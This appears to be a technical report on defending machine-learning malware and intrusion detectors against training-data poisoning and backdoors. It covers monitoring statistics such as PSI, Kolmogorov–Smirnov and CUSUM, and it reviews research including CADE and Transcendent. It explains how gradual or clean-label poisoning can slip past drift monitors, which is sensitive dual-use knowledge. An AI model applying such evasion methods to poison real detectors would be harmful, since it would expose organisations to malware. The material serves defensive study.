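Old malware families belong in the test set because attackers reuse them, sometimes with small changes. The set also needs files from new families as they appear. The company should add new files in dated batches and leave earlier batches unchanged. It can then run both versions of the detector on each batch and track results on the older batches over many updates.

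Altered copies of known malware are also useful test files. Angioni and colleagues show that a new image classifier can be more resistant to manipulated images on average than the previous version, yet be fooled by manipulations of particular images that didn't fool the previous version. If the same happens in a malware detector, the new version may still flag a reference file but miss slightly altered copies of it. The reference set can't cover every change, and it won't reveal a backdoor if none of its files contain the trigger.

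Someone other than the team that trains the detector should keep the reference set, and the training system should have no access to it. If reference files enter the training data, the detector can learn the correct answers for those files while missing the rest of the family. An attacker who knows the reference files could cause this on purpose. Before each test, the company should check the new training data for exact or near copies of reference files.

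An experiment with federated learning shows the value of test data that the attacker can't see. *BaFFLe* (Andreina, Marson and colleagues, 2020) describes a defence in which participants test each new version of an image classifier on their own private images. They compare its changes in error for each class with those in earlier updates, then vote on whether to reject it. When the attacker designed poisoned updates to pass this kind of test, a server testing alone missed a third of them in two of the three settings. The server and participants together missed none. These attacks replaced much of the shared model at once, so they may have been easier to find than a few mislabelled files in a large training set.

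Andreina and colleagues also found that the test needs a long enough history. On a dataset of handwritten characters, it missed every poisoned update when its baseline was the last 10 changes, but caught them all when the baseline was the last 20 and participants took part in the testing.

Comparing each version only with the last can miss a gradual attack. Suppose an attacker lowers recall on one family by five points in each of six updates, for a total loss of 30 points. With 60 independent files and an alarm at nine flips, the company has about a 5% chance of catching each step and about a one in four chance of catching at least one.

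The company can find this loss by also comparing the new version with an older one that it has checked thoroughly and stored where the training system can't change it. Legitimate changes also accumulate, so the normal flip rate will be higher in this comparison. If that rate were 8%, the company would have to set the alarm at 15 flips, but it would still catch the 30-point loss about 99% of the time.

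## Watching a deployed detector's outputs over time

A reference set contains only files the company has already collected, so it can't reveal errors on malware that appears later. To find those errors, the company has to monitor the detector's outputs on live traffic. This is harder than testing on fixed files, because both the traffic and the detector change, and nobody knows at first which of the files the detector passed were malicious.

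### What a company can measure without labels

Most of the available measurements need no labels, but the most direct one, recall by family, does. Each responds to some kinds of tampering and not to others:

| Measurement | Tampering that would move it | Tampering that could leave it almost unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Distribution of scores | Poisoning that lowers the scores of many files | A raised threshold, or an exception for one small family |
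| Number of alerts of each type | A raised threshold, or poisoning that protects one type of attack | A backdoor whose trigger hasn't appeared yet |
| Confidence (distance of scores from the threshold) | A partly learned exception that leaves files near the threshold | A backdoor that produces confident wrong verdicts |
| Disagreement with a second detector | Tampering that affects only one of the two | Poisoned data that trained both |
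| Feature attributions (how much each feature adds to a score) | Poisoning that makes the model rely on different features | A raised threshold, or a trigger that few files carry |
| Recall by family (needs confirmed labels) | Any tampering that makes the model miss the family | Misses that nobody ever confirms |

Alert counts are the easiest output to collect but are hard to interpret. If alerts for one type of attack halve, the detector may be missing half of the attacks, or the attackers may have moved on to something else.

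Counting disagreements with a second detector can be far more sensitive than watching the alert total. In the earlier example, a poisoned update cut detections of one family by 37 in a million files, too few to notice in the alert total. If the company still runs the previous model alongside the new one, and the two normally disagree on 200 files in a million, the lost detections raise that number to 237. Chance typically changes it by only about 14. If the company also groups these files by similarity, 37 files from one family are hard to overlook.

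Monitoring a detector's confidence can miss most of its errors. In *A Reliable Stream Learning Model for Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, Horchulhack, Viegas and Santin (2026) trained a group of classifiers on January 2014 traffic from a link between Japan and the United States, and tested it on the rest of the year. The system set an event aside when too few of its classifiers were confident. Without updates, it missed about 15% of attacks on average and wrongly flagged about 5% of normal traffic, yet it set aside only 1.09% of events, so it must have made most of its errors with high confidence.

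### The stability index and a two-sample test

The population stability index (PSI) compares two distributions that have been sorted into the same bins. If eᵢ is the share of files in bin i during a reference period and aᵢ is the share now, then

PSI = Σ (aᵢ − eᵢ) × ln(aᵢ / eᵢ).

The index is zero if the shares are identical and grows as they move apart. In this invented example, half of a detector's alerts disappear:

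| Score | Reference month | This week | Contribution to PSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.1 | 90% | 90% | 0 |
| 0.1 to 0.5 | 6% | 7% | 0.0015 |
| 0.5 to 0.871 | 2% | 2% | 0 |
| Above 0.871 | 2% | 1% | 0.0069 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.0085 |

Under a common rule of thumb from credit scoring, a PSI below 0.1 counts as stable and one above 0.25 as a large change, so the 0.0085 here would count as stable. But the rule suits populations that are spread fairly evenly over the bins, and almost all of a threat detector's files have low scores. With a million files in each period, random sampling alone would produce a PSI of only about 0.000006, so 0.0085 is far larger than chance would explain. A company should base its alarm threshold on PSI values from past weeks and calculate a separate index for high-scoring files.

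The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test needs no bins. Let F(s) be the share of files with a score of s or less. The test statistic is the largest gap between the old and new curves:

D = max over s of |F_new(s) − F_old(s)|.

For n new and m old files, the gap is significant at the 5% level if

D > 1.36 × √((n + m) / (n × m)).

In the example, the largest gap at the bin boundaries is 0.01. This is below the significance limit of 0.019 for 10,000 files in each period, but above the limit of 0.006 for 100,000. With a million files, the limit drops to 0.0019. Ordinary differences between a Monday and a Sunday would then set off the test constantly, but the 37 lost detections would widen the gap by at most 0.000037 and still go unnoticed.

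Larger samples therefore don't solve the problem of targeted poisoning. *Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection* (Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2025) also proves that common drift tests miss some kinds of drift.

### Adding up small losses with CUSUM

If a company has confirmed labels for a family, it can track the family's miss rate directly. The cumulative sum method, or CUSUM, adds up each day's excess misses, so several moderately bad days count as much as one very bad day.

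Suppose the company confirms 20 samples of a family every day, and the detector normally misses 5% of them. A poisoned update raises the miss rate to 30%. The method works as follows:

1. Work out the usual number of misses, here 20 × 0.05 = 1 a day, and the number that the company wants to detect, here 20 × 0.30 = 6.
2. Choose an allowance k between the two. For miss rates p₀ and p₁ and n samples a day, the best value is k = n × ln((1 − p₀)/(1 − p₁)) / ln(p₁(1 − p₀)/(p₀(1 − p₁))). This gives 2.9, which the company can round to 3.
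3. Start the statistic S at zero. Each day, add the number of misses and subtract the allowance. If the result is negative, reset it to zero: Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − k).
4. Raise an alarm when S reaches a threshold h, here 12.

Before the attack, the expected movement is 1 − 3 = −2 a day, so the statistic stays at or near zero. Afterwards it is 6 − 3 = +3 a day. One possible course of events is:

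| Day | Misses | Misses minus allowance | Statistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two days before the update | 4 | +1 | 1 |
| One day before the update | 1 | −2 | 0 |
| 1 | 5 | +2 | 2 |
| 2 | 7 | +4 | 6 |
| 3 | 4 | +1 | 7 |
| 4 | 8 | +5 | 12 (alarm) |

At three points a day, the statistic would reach 12 in four days. On average it takes about four and a half, because daily counts vary and the statistic usually overshoots the threshold. The alarm comes within a week more than 95% of the time.

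A threshold of 12 allows for the detector's tendency to miss near-copies together. If it missed each sample independently, a threshold of 6 would give a false alarm only about once in 4,000 years and would detect the attack two days sooner. But if the 20 daily samples were four groups of five near-copies, a threshold of 6 would give a false alarm about every eight weeks. With a threshold of 12, false alarms would be more than two years apart. A company that monitors 50 families would still get one every two or three weeks, so it should count each group of near-copies once or raise the threshold further.

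The allowance also limits which attacks the method can detect. If the attack raised the miss rate to only 15%, the detector would miss three samples a day on average, and the statistic would not tend to rise. The company could run a second CUSUM with an allowance of 2 to detect an increase this small, but at the same threshold it would raise more false alarms.

### The effect of late labels

If every label arrives ten days late, the statistic follows the same path ten days later, so the alarm comes on average about 14.5 days after the update instead of 4.5. Among the confirmed samples alone, the number of extra misses before the alarm grows from about 20 to about 70.

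Labels for missed malware often take longer to arrive than labels for detected malware, because an alert prompts someone to look at the file. Suppose the company confirms detections on the same day and misses ten days later. Just after the attack, it sees that day's 14 detections and one miss from before the update, an apparent miss rate of 6.7%. Little seems to have changed from the previous day's rate of 5%. To avoid this error, the company should group samples by the day the detector scored them and wait until most labels for that day have arrived.

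Waiting can improve the labels, though. Horchulhack and colleagues propose storing uncertain network events until experts or signature-based tools can label them. They tested delays of 30, 60 and 90 days before adding the labelled events to an update, and the share of events set aside rose only from 0.38% to 0.56%. They conclude that a three-month delay does little harm, but they also report a 32.1% difference in AUC between the shortest and longest delays, which is hard to reconcile with that conclusion. Even if such a delay is acceptable for retraining, it may be much too long for raising an alarm.

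### Labels that don't depend on the detector

CUSUM works only if someone finds the misses. In the example, the poisoned detector misses six of the family's 20 daily samples. If the company takes its labels from the feed that poisoned the detector, and the feed labels those six files as benign, the company counts 14 malicious files and 14 detections, so measured recall is 100%, higher than before the attack. Measured recall is also 100% if the company counts a file as malicious only when its own detector flagged it.

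A second model doesn't necessarily provide independent labels either. *Dual Adaptive Windows toward Concept-Drift in Online Network Intrusion Detection* (Hu, Ma and colleagues, 2025) compared several intrusion detectors on three days of network traffic. One of them, INSOMNIA, checks its neural network against labels estimated by a second, simpler classifier. INSOMNIA caught only 49% of attacks on average, compared with 99.7% for a system given the true labels. The two systems also used different models and training procedures, so the labels may not explain the whole gap. Hu and colleagues also found that INSOMNIA had particular trouble with rare attacks, which a targeted attacker would be likely to protect.

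Incident investigations are the hardest source for an attacker to influence. Investigators start from stolen data or a damaged computer and work back to the file responsible, regardless of the detector's verdict. But investigations take days or weeks and cover only the attacks that somebody noticed, so a malware family that quietly steals passwords may never appear in them.

A sandbox can produce a result within minutes. The result is independent evidence if the company judges the program by its actions rather than by a score from a model trained on the same feed. Some malware stays inactive in a sandbox, so a run in which nothing happens is inconclusive.

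Signatures work immediately but confirm only known malware. A private list of signatures written by the company's own analysts is a better check than the votes of outside antivirus engines, which Yang and colleagues changed in their Bi-Iocane experiments. Signatures are especially useful for catching a crude attack, in which the detector starts to miss files that match a known hash.

A frozen older model gives a verdict on every file immediately, and poisoning that happened after the company stored the model can't affect it. However, its verdict is only a reason to examine a file more closely and shouldn't be treated as a label, because the model gets worse at recognising new malware over time. If the poisoning began before the company stored it, the frozen and deployed models may also make the same mistake.

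These sources work better together. In the example of the two models that disagree on 237 files in a million, the company could run all 237 in a sandbox to find most of the misses that the update caused. If it instead examined 1,000 passed files a day at random, it would find one of the family's files about every 25 days, because the roughly 990,000 files that the poisoned detector passes include only about 40 of the family's 50. It should still examine some passed files at random, because malware that both models miss will never appear among the disagreements.

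### Delay, false alarms and labelling costs in practice

In *Online Framework for Intrusion Detection Systems with Explainable Concept Drift Detection*, Drago, Lorusso and colleagues (2026) tested drift alarms with and without labels. They used NSL-KDD, an old but common collection of about 148,500 network connection records, divided into batches of 1,000. They arranged the records so that unfamiliar traffic appeared suddenly around the 65th batch and disappeared around the 85th. They trained two models on the first batch and did not update them afterwards.

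Two of the alarms monitored the models' errors. ADWIN compares the older and newer parts of a window whose length it adjusts, and KSWIN applies a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to a sliding window. Both detected the change, but ADWIN reacted later and KSWIN raised a false alarm during the period of unfamiliar traffic. Both needed the correct label for every record.

Drago and colleagues' own method uses feature attributions, which need no labels. Let I_ref(f) be the average importance of feature f in a reference batch and I_new(f) its importance in the latest one. For the set U of features that rank near the top in either batch, the score is

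δ = (1/|U|) × Σ |I_new(f) − I_ref(f)| / (max(|I_new(f)|, |I_ref(f)|) + ε),

where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. A feature whose importance drops from 0.5 to 0.3 contributes 0.2/0.5, or 0.4. The score is close to 0 if the model relies on the same features as before and close to 1 if it relies on entirely different ones.

The method noticed the changes with a slight delay. When Drago and colleagues used it to decide when to retrain, they needed labels for only 5.4% of the records, or about eight batches. Accuracy suffered somewhat:

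| Model | Accuracy with all labels | Accuracy with 5.4% of labels |
|---|---|---|
| AXGBoost (boosted trees) | 97.8% | 93.3% |
| ARF (random forest) | 98.9% | 96.6% |

The error rate roughly tripled for both models, though Drago and colleagues call the performance comparable. The increase may still be worth accepting for a company that would otherwise have to label every connection.

The experiment provides little evidence about poisoning, because the change affected a large part of the traffic at once. A targeted attack on one family would barely alter the average importance of any feature. Automatic retraining could help an attacker who causes the drift, since the system responds to an alarm by learning from the newest data. Drago and colleagues suggest filtering out the most unusual records in each batch as a future improvement.

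A good alarm can help a lot when labels are available. Hu and colleagues' own system raises an alarm and replaces its classifier when the pattern of recent errors changes. They divided a week of traffic into 41 windows and counted a window as failed if accuracy was well below average or false positives were far above it. The classifier failed in 18 windows without the alarm and in 5 with it. But the system received the true label right after each prediction, which a company can't expect for attacks its detector missed.

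### Gradual poisoning

Poisoning spread over many small steps, each within normal variation, can escape both live monitoring and comparisons between successive versions of the detector. If the company keeps updating its baseline for normal behaviour, the baseline shifts with the attack.

Suppose the miss rate in the CUSUM example rises by one percentage point a week, from 5% to 30%. A company that sets its allowance at two misses above the daily average of the previous four weeks would seldom detect the rise. Each week, the detector misses only about half a sample a day more than that average, so the statistic tends to fall by 1.5 a day throughout the attack. If the allowance is instead fixed at 3, the statistic starts to climb once the miss rate passes 15%, after about ten weeks, and the alarm follows soon afterwards.

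Early research on this problem studied network anomaly detectors, which learn only from normal traffic. In *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA*, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2008) studied a detector that relearned the normal pattern of traffic between 12 sites of a research network every week. The attacker sent extra traffic to make one connection seem naturally variable, which made the detector more likely to miss a later flood of traffic on it. An average of 10% more traffic during one week raised the detector's miss rate from 4% to 24%. When the attacker instead increased the traffic by 5% from week to week, the chance of evading detection reached 50% after three weeks.

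*Antidote*, a follow-up by Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009), presents a defence that replaces the detector's statistical method with one less sensitive to extreme values. This makes the baseline harder to move, though the detector still learns from traffic that an attacker can influence.

Kloft and Laskov (2012), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, worked out how fast a baseline can move. Their detector averages n past data points to find a centre and flags anything more than a fixed distance, the radius, away from it. Let D be how far the attacker has moved the centre, measured in radii, after adding i points. If each new point replaces an old one, then at worst

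D = i / n.

If the detector keeps all its old data, then

D ≤ ln(1 + i / n).

For a detector that starts with 1,000 points, an attacker who controls all new data would need at least this many points:

| Distance to move the centre | Old points replaced | All old points kept |
|---|---|---|
| 0.18 radii | 180 | 197 |
| 1 radius | 1,000 | 1,718 |
| 3 radii | 3,000 | 19,086 |

Keeping old data is a strong defence against large movements of the baseline but makes little difference to small ones. In Kloft and Laskov's tests on web requests to a research institute, typical examples of 20 kinds of attack lay only 0.06 to 0.18 radii outside the boundary. Slowing the baseline's movement would have given almost no extra protection against these attacks, but fixing the baseline would have prevented any movement.

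The attacker's share of the traffic matters more. Honest data keeps pulling the centre back towards its original position, and the pull gets stronger the further the centre has moved. If the attacker supplies a share ν of the data, the two forces balance at

D = ν / (1 − ν),

and on average the centre never gets further than that, however long the attack lasts. With 5% of the traffic, the attacker can move it by 0.053 radii, which is not quite enough for the easiest of the 20 attacks. The hardest required about 15%. In a simulation of that attack, the attacker failed with 14% of the traffic and succeeded with 16%.

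Kloft and Laskov also suggest stopping updates when false alarms increase. As the detector's centre moves towards the attack, ordinary requests on the opposite side fall outside the boundary and set off alarms. In their tests, a limit of 0.5% worked without interrupting normal operation. Their results assume that the detector started with clean data and that ordinary traffic stays centred on the same point. If that point moves, ordinary traffic no longer pulls the detector's centre back to a safe position.

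Kravchik and Shabtai (2020), in *Can't Boil This Frog*, studied neural networks that monitor industrial equipment and suggest that these resist poisoning better than detectors in other fields. Kravchik, Demetrio and colleagues, in *Practical Evaluation of Poisoning Attacks on Online Anomaly Detectors*, describe how an attacker who controls some of the sensors can still poison these networks by sending false signals while they retrain.

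A stability index that always compares this week with last month can miss a slow attack because its baseline keeps moving. As with model versions, a company should also compare each week with a fixed period that it has checked carefully, though it will eventually have to choose a new one as legitimate changes accumulate. If it does so without first checking recall on confirmed samples, it may treat the attacker's progress as normal. Abstractions Lab's *Best practices for robust AD with resilience to adversarial interference* advises teams to require an analyst's approval before accepting a large change in the baseline, and to freeze updates when they see unusual drift.

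## Telling poisoning from ordinary change

An alarm shows that a detector's outputs have changed, but not why. If the detector starts to miss more malware, criminals may have released a new family, a data feed may have supplied bad labels, or someone may have poisoned the training data. The cause matters because companies usually respond to ordinary change by retraining on the newest files. If those files contain poison, retraining builds the error into the model.

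### Ordinary causes of the same alarm

Malware families change for several reasons, according to *Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations* (2026). Malware writers fix mistakes, add functions and adapt their programs to other systems. They also disguise the programs to avoid detection. New compilers and software libraries alter the files even when the writer's own code stays the same.

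New benign software can raise an alarm too. If a popular program starts to encrypt its users' files for backup, its features may resemble those of ransomware. A feed can also go wrong by accident, for example if a supplier mixes up two label columns or sends incomplete files.

Deliberate evasion is an ordinary cause of change. Sethi and Kantardzic (2018), in *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data*, list three traits of the drift it produces: the drift affects only malicious items, depends on the deployed classifier, and lowers that classifier's performance. These traits are poor signs of poisoning, because some poisoning attacks, such as clean-label backdoors, alter benign training files, and because almost every successful malware author adapts to deployed detectors.

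*Trident* (2026) cites a finding that malware developers often upload early versions to services such as VirusTotal and revise them until no product flags them. This leaves a series of similar files with fewer and fewer detections, which looks much like an attempt to poison the feed. The series can also have the same effect as poisoning if a company collects the last few versions and labels them benign.

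### How automatic retraining takes in poison

*Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (2026) compares never retraining, retraining at fixed intervals, and retraining only after a drift alarm. Waiting for an alarm saves computation, but it gives anyone who can set off the alarm some control over when the company retrains the model.

As with active learning, the attacker may influence which files the company trains on. Yudin, Reddy and colleagues point out in *Backdoor Attacks During Retraining of Machine Learning Models* (2024) that poisoned files can look unusual, so a drift detector may select them for training.

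*Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining* (Korycki and Krawczyk, 2020) describes further harms. False drift can make a company replace a good model when nothing has really changed. Poison that arrives during a real change can make the detector adapt to it more slowly. Even if experts recognise the poison, checking it takes time they needed for other files. *Transcending Transcend* (Barbero, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2020) cites an estimate that an average company can label 80 samples a day. If an attacker supplies 60 of those, only 20 are left for everything else.

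### Evidence that separates the causes

No single piece of evidence identifies poisoning, but several together can make it much more or less likely:

| Evidence | New malware or software | Faulty feed | Poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files that the detector gets wrong | A new or changed family or program | Often many unrelated families | One family, or files that share a pattern |
| Source of the related training files | Many customers and feeds | One feed | Often a few accounts, seldom customers' computers |
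| Start of the errors | When the new files appeared | After an update trained on the bad data | After an update trained on the poison |
| Labels of nearly identical files | Mostly agree | Conflict in many families | Conflict around the target, or agree if the poison is clean-label |
| Verdict of an older, trusted model on the same files | Usually wrong too | Usually right | Usually right |

The quickest check is to run an older version of the detector on the files that the current one misses. If the older version misses them too, the latest update didn't cause the problem, and new malware is the more likely explanation. If the older version catches them, the update caused the misses, though retraining on clean data also makes a detector miss some files it used to catch.

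Conflicting labels need more care. If 30 of 40 nearly identical files are labelled malicious and 10 benign, and the company requires five antivirus votes to label a file malicious, the ten may have received four votes and the others five. Poisoning is more plausible if all ten came from one new account and no customer ever encountered them. The lack of a common source doesn't rule out poisoning, though, because poison can arrive from several sources, which Korycki and Krawczyk note makes it harder to detect.

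Attacks are probably much rarer than ordinary changes, so even a good sign of poisoning will mostly turn up in harmless cases. Suppose a company investigates 200 alarms a year, and poisoning causes one of them. If 90% of poisonings but only 10% of ordinary changes are concentrated in one family, about 21 alarms will show this sign, and each has about a 4% chance of being an attack. A second sign that is equally informative and independent, such as a common source, raises the chance to 29%, and a third raises it to 79%. Real signs are not fully independent, so the increases would be smaller. For example, a partner that specialises in one new family produces both a concentration in that family and a common source.

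It is also hard to infer intent from the evidence. A supplier's labelling mistake that affects only one family can look the same as an attack in every row of the table. The company has to correct the labels in either case, but after an attack it should also search for other altered files and expect another attempt.

### CADE: distance from known classes

Some drift detectors score each file separately, so analysts can see which files are unusual. *CADE* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2021) describes one that measures how far a file lies from the classes in the training data, such as malware families. It uses an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses a file's features into a short list of numbers and learns to rebuild the features from that list. Training also pulls files of the same class together and pushes different classes apart, so each class forms a cluster around a centre.

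The drift score of a file for class i is

Aᵢ = |dᵢ − mᵢ| / MADᵢ,

where dᵢ is the file's distance from the centre of the class and mᵢ is the median distance of the training files in that class. MADᵢ measures how much those distances vary. It is the median of their differences from mᵢ, multiplied by a constant that is usually 1.4826. CADE treats a file as drifting if its score is above 3.5 for every class.

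In a small example, five training files lie 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.3 from the centre of their class. The median is 1.0. The differences from it are 0.2, 0.1, 0, 0.1 and 0.3, with a median of 0.1, so the MAD is about 0.148. New files would score as follows:

| Distance from the centre | Calculation | Score | Outlier for this class? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 0.4 / 0.148 | 2.7 | No |
| 2.0 | 1.0 / 0.148 | 6.7 | Yes |
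| 0.4 | 0.6 / 0.148 | 4.0 | Yes |

The formula uses the absolute difference, so a file can count as an outlier because it is unusually close to the centre, as the last row shows.

Yang, Guo and colleagues tested CADE on 3,317 Android malware samples from eight families. They left one family at a time out of the training data and checked whether CADE flagged its samples as drifting. The average F1 score was 0.96, against 0.80 for an earlier method, Transcend. On network traffic, CADE also scored 0.96 and Transcend scored 0.65. On a security company's Windows malware, CADE trained on 10 families and scored 0.95 in a test with 160 unseen families.

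CADE did worse when the unseen family was FakeInstaller. By the time it had flagged every FakeInstaller sample, 18% of the files it had flagged came from other families. Many belonged to two known families that had few early samples in the training data and later developed many variants. An analyst might still want to see those files, but they show that a high score can come from ordinary change in a known family.

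CADE can also show which features make a file unusual. It looks for a small set of features that, if changed to the values of a typical file, would bring the file close to the nearest centre. For one Android family, changing the selected features cut the average distance from 5.36 to 0.07. Seeing these features could help an analyst tell a new malicious function from a block of meaningless padding, though either could appear in an ordinary new variant.

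*Going Proactive and Explanatory Against Malware Concept Drift* (2024) argues that CADE can miss changes that matter to a particular classifier, because its autoencoder learns separately from that classifier. For the same reason, CADE can't reveal tampering with the classifier. If someone raises the classifier's threshold, every file keeps the same CADE score.

### Transcendent: how typical a file is of its predicted class

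Barbero and colleagues developed Transcendent, an improved version of Transcend, to find verdicts that a company shouldn't trust. It compares each file with known members of the class that the classifier predicts for it. The comparison uses a nonconformity score, which is higher for less typical files. If the classifier separates malicious from benign files with a straight boundary, the score can be the negative of the file's distance from that boundary, so files nearest the boundary count as the least typical.

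The main measure is the p-value:

p = (known files in the class with a nonconformity score at least as high as the new file's) / (all known files in the class).

Take ten known benign files that lie 0.2, 0.3, 0.6, 0.9, 1.1, 1.4, 1.6, 2.0, 2.3 and 2.8 from the boundary. The classifier calls three new files benign, and the company rejects any verdict with a p-value below 0.25:

| Distance of the new file | Known files at least as close to the boundary | p-value | Verdict |
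|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 of 10 | 0.2 | Rejected |
| 1.2 | 5 of 10 | 0.5 | Accepted |
| 3.5 | 10 of 10 | 1.0 | Accepted |

If the file at 3.5 were malware with a trigger, Transcendent would rate it as a perfectly typical benign file. A strong backdoor moves malware far onto the benign side of the boundary, and this version of the method rates files there as the most typical benign ones.

Transcendent's credibility score is the p-value for the predicted class. It can also consider the other classes through a confidence score, which is 1 minus the highest p-value among them. A file classified as benign, with p-values of 0.32 for benign and 0.08 for malicious, has a credibility of 0.32 and a confidence of 0.92. It fits neither class especially well, but it fits the malicious class much worse.

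The rejection threshold determines how much work the analysts get. If nothing has changed, p-values are spread roughly evenly between 0 and 1, so a threshold of 0.05 rejects about 5% of ordinary files. A company that receives 100,000 files a day would get about 5,000 rejections. To stay within 80 a day, it would need a threshold of about 0.0008.

Grouping rejected files by similarity and source makes better use of the analysts' time. With 20 groups, they could check four files from each. Four randomly chosen files would include at least one wrong label 94% of the time if half the labels in the group were wrong, and 34% of the time if a tenth were.

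Barbero and colleagues tested Transcendent on about 259,000 Android apps, training on apps from 2014 and testing month by month on the following four years. They report that it outperformed earlier methods. The original Transcend experiment simulated drift by combining two different datasets. Its training and test malware differed far more than malware does in the later, more natural data, which made drifting files easier to find. Barbero and colleagues also estimate that the original procedure would have taken 1.9 years of processor time on their data, while Transcendent's versions took 12 to 46 hours.

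### Do poisoned files look unusual?

CADE and Transcendent look for unusual files rather than poison, but they can still stop a backdoor attack if the triggered malware looks unusual enough for analysts to find it. Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026) tested how often this happens in *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, using Windows files from BODMAS and Android apps from AndroZoo and averaging results over 30 runs. The company in their experiment retrained both its classifier and its drift detector on data that included correctly labelled poison. An attack succeeded only if the classifier labelled the triggered malware as benign and the file wasn't unusual enough to be among the 500 that analysts inspected.

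On their own, the classifiers missed most triggered malware. With 100 poisoned files, about 0.3% of the training data, the Windows classifier let through between 87% and 100% of triggered malware, depending on the trigger. The Android classifier let through more than 99% with every amount of poison tested, from 500 to 4,000 files.

Attacks worked less reliably when the company also used a drift detector with an autoencoder. In some settings, the combined success rate fell as the amount of poison increased. Yang, Lie and Papernot attribute this to the autoencoder having to keep many similar poisoned files apart in its compressed space so that it can rebuild each one accurately. There is little room near the benign centre, so it learns to place files with the trigger further out, where they look more unusual.

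Their measurements support this explanation only in part. The table shows how the average distance of triggered files from the benign centre changed between the smallest and largest amounts of poison. The smaller autoencoder compresses each file to 8 numbers and the larger one to 128. The columns stand for triggers fitted to three different substitute models:

| Data and the company's autoencoder | Classifier | Larger autoencoder | Smaller autoencoder |
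|---|---|---|---|
| Windows, smaller | −6% | +70% | +103% |
| Windows, larger | −17% | −35% | −6% |
| Android, smaller | −16% | +11% | +5% |
| Android, larger | +13% | +37% | +39% |

The Windows results mostly fit. Two of the three triggers moved outwards in the smaller autoencoder, while all three moved inwards in the larger one, which has more room. But on Android, the larger autoencoder showed the bigger increases. Perhaps the smaller one had already run out of room at 500 poisoned files, the lowest amount tested, but the experiment doesn't settle this.

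A company therefore can't count on an attacker adding enough poison to reveal the attack. The choice of drift detector also matters. Yang, Lie and Papernot tested evasion without poisoning on the Windows data and found that Transcendent gave much less protection with the classifier's internal representation than with a separate autoencoder. A drift detector that relies on the classifier's representation of a file probably makes some of the same mistakes.

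The experiment also assumed that analysts could inspect a large share of the files and would recognise all the malware they inspected. The 500 files they checked were 8% of the month's Windows files and 12% of the Android apps. A company that can check 80 files out of 100,000 inspects only 0.08%, so a triggered file would have to look far more unusual to be selected.

### Separating valid from adversarial drift in a stream

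Korycki and Krawczyk designed a drift detector to respond to real changes but not to poison. They expect real drift to become more common in the data over time, whereas poison usually makes up a small share and may come and go.

Korycki and Krawczyk's detector is a neural network that learns to rebuild items from the stream, much as an autoencoder does. It tracks the trend in its errors from batch to batch, and signals drift when the trend in one batch no longer helps to predict the trend in the next. To resist poisoning, it also limits the influence of extreme items on training and switches off inputs that look like noise.

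They compared it with five existing drift detectors on 12 data streams of one million to 9.6 million items. Two of the streams concerned network attacks. They tested two kinds of poisoning:

- They gave wrong labels to between 5% and 25% of the items, chosen at random.
- They inserted between 10 and 100 groups of 250 artificial items, with each group forming a consistent false pattern.

The new detector ranked first on all 12 streams against both the random errors and the groups. Although the groups made up at most 2.5% of any stream, they damaged the existing detectors more than the random errors did. In the largest group attacks, the classifiers that relied on the existing detectors did worse than random guessing. Limiting extreme items helped more against random errors, while switching off noisy inputs helped more against the groups.

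The size of the advantage is harder to judge. The published formula defines the robustness score as the share of accuracy that a system loses under attack, so a lower score should be better, but the tables rank higher scores as better.

The tests also do not show that the method would find a targeted attack, because random label errors in 5% of a stream are far more disruptive than a few hundred mislabelled files near one target. The assumption about real drift can also fail in two ways. A new malware family may be rare and disappear within weeks, so a system that ignores small, brief changes could miss it. Gradual poisoning can grow steadily for months, like real drift.

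### Adding noise to an input

Yudin and colleagues start from the assumption that the model already has a backdoor and try to recognise inputs that carry the trigger. They replace some of an input's most important features with values from other samples, many times over, and measure how much the model's raw score for malware changes on average:

change = |average score with noise − original score| / |original score| × 100%.

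Suppose a malicious input with a trigger has a raw score of −4, so the model calls it benign. If the noise damages the trigger, the average score might rise to +5, a change of 225%. An ordinary benign input whose score goes from −4 to −2 changes by only 50%.

They first tested the method on network models that distinguish botnet traffic from benign applications. The attacks were clean-label backdoors, with a trigger in 5% of the benign training samples. Each model had one application or botnet missing from its training data, which served as ordinary drift. When the missing application was Gmail, the average changes at one noise level were roughly:

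| Input | Change in raw score |
|---|---|
| Malicious traffic with the trigger | 225% |
| Gmail traffic, new to the model | 150% |
| Other clean traffic | 25% to 75% |

The averages are far apart, but a company would still have to choose a cut-off for single inputs. Across eight poisoned models, cut-offs of about 140% to 160% gave the best results. The average for Gmail, the new application, falls within that range, so such a cut-off could treat much of its traffic as poisoned. When the missing traffic came from the Tinba botnet, the triggered inputs still stood out, but the method couldn't distinguish Tinba from familiar clean traffic.

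In a second test, on about 152,000 Android apps from 2015 and 2016, Yudin and colleagues poisoned 2% of the training data. Triggered apps again changed the most, followed by malware from unfamiliar families. CADE couldn't separate the two groups because both were scattered through its compressed space. An earlier detector of poisoned inputs also had trouble with unfamiliar data, and its error rate rose from 32% on the network traffic to 72% in the test with Gmail.

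The noise test measures change as a percentage of the original score, so it exaggerates small shifts when that score is close to zero. An input that moves from −0.5 to +0.5 changes by 200%, although both scores indicate low confidence. The test also depends on the input containing a trigger that noise can damage. If mislabelled files have trained a detector to miss a whole malware family, the family's ordinary features produce the benign verdict, and the experiments don't show whether noise would reveal that.

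### Filtering training data by its effect on accuracy

At the University of Málaga, Lara-Gutierrez, Fernandez-Gago and Onieva (2025), in *A Framework for Drift Detection and Adaptation*, combined a drift alarm with a filter for poisoned training data. The alarm compares the average error in two windows of n network records. It goes off if the difference exceeds

ε = √(ln(1/δ) / (2n)),

where δ controls how often chance alone may trigger it. With δ = 10⁻⁷ and n = 1,000, ε is about 0.09, so the error rate has to change by nine percentage points. To detect a rise of half a point, as a targeted attack might cause, each window would need about 322,000 labelled records.

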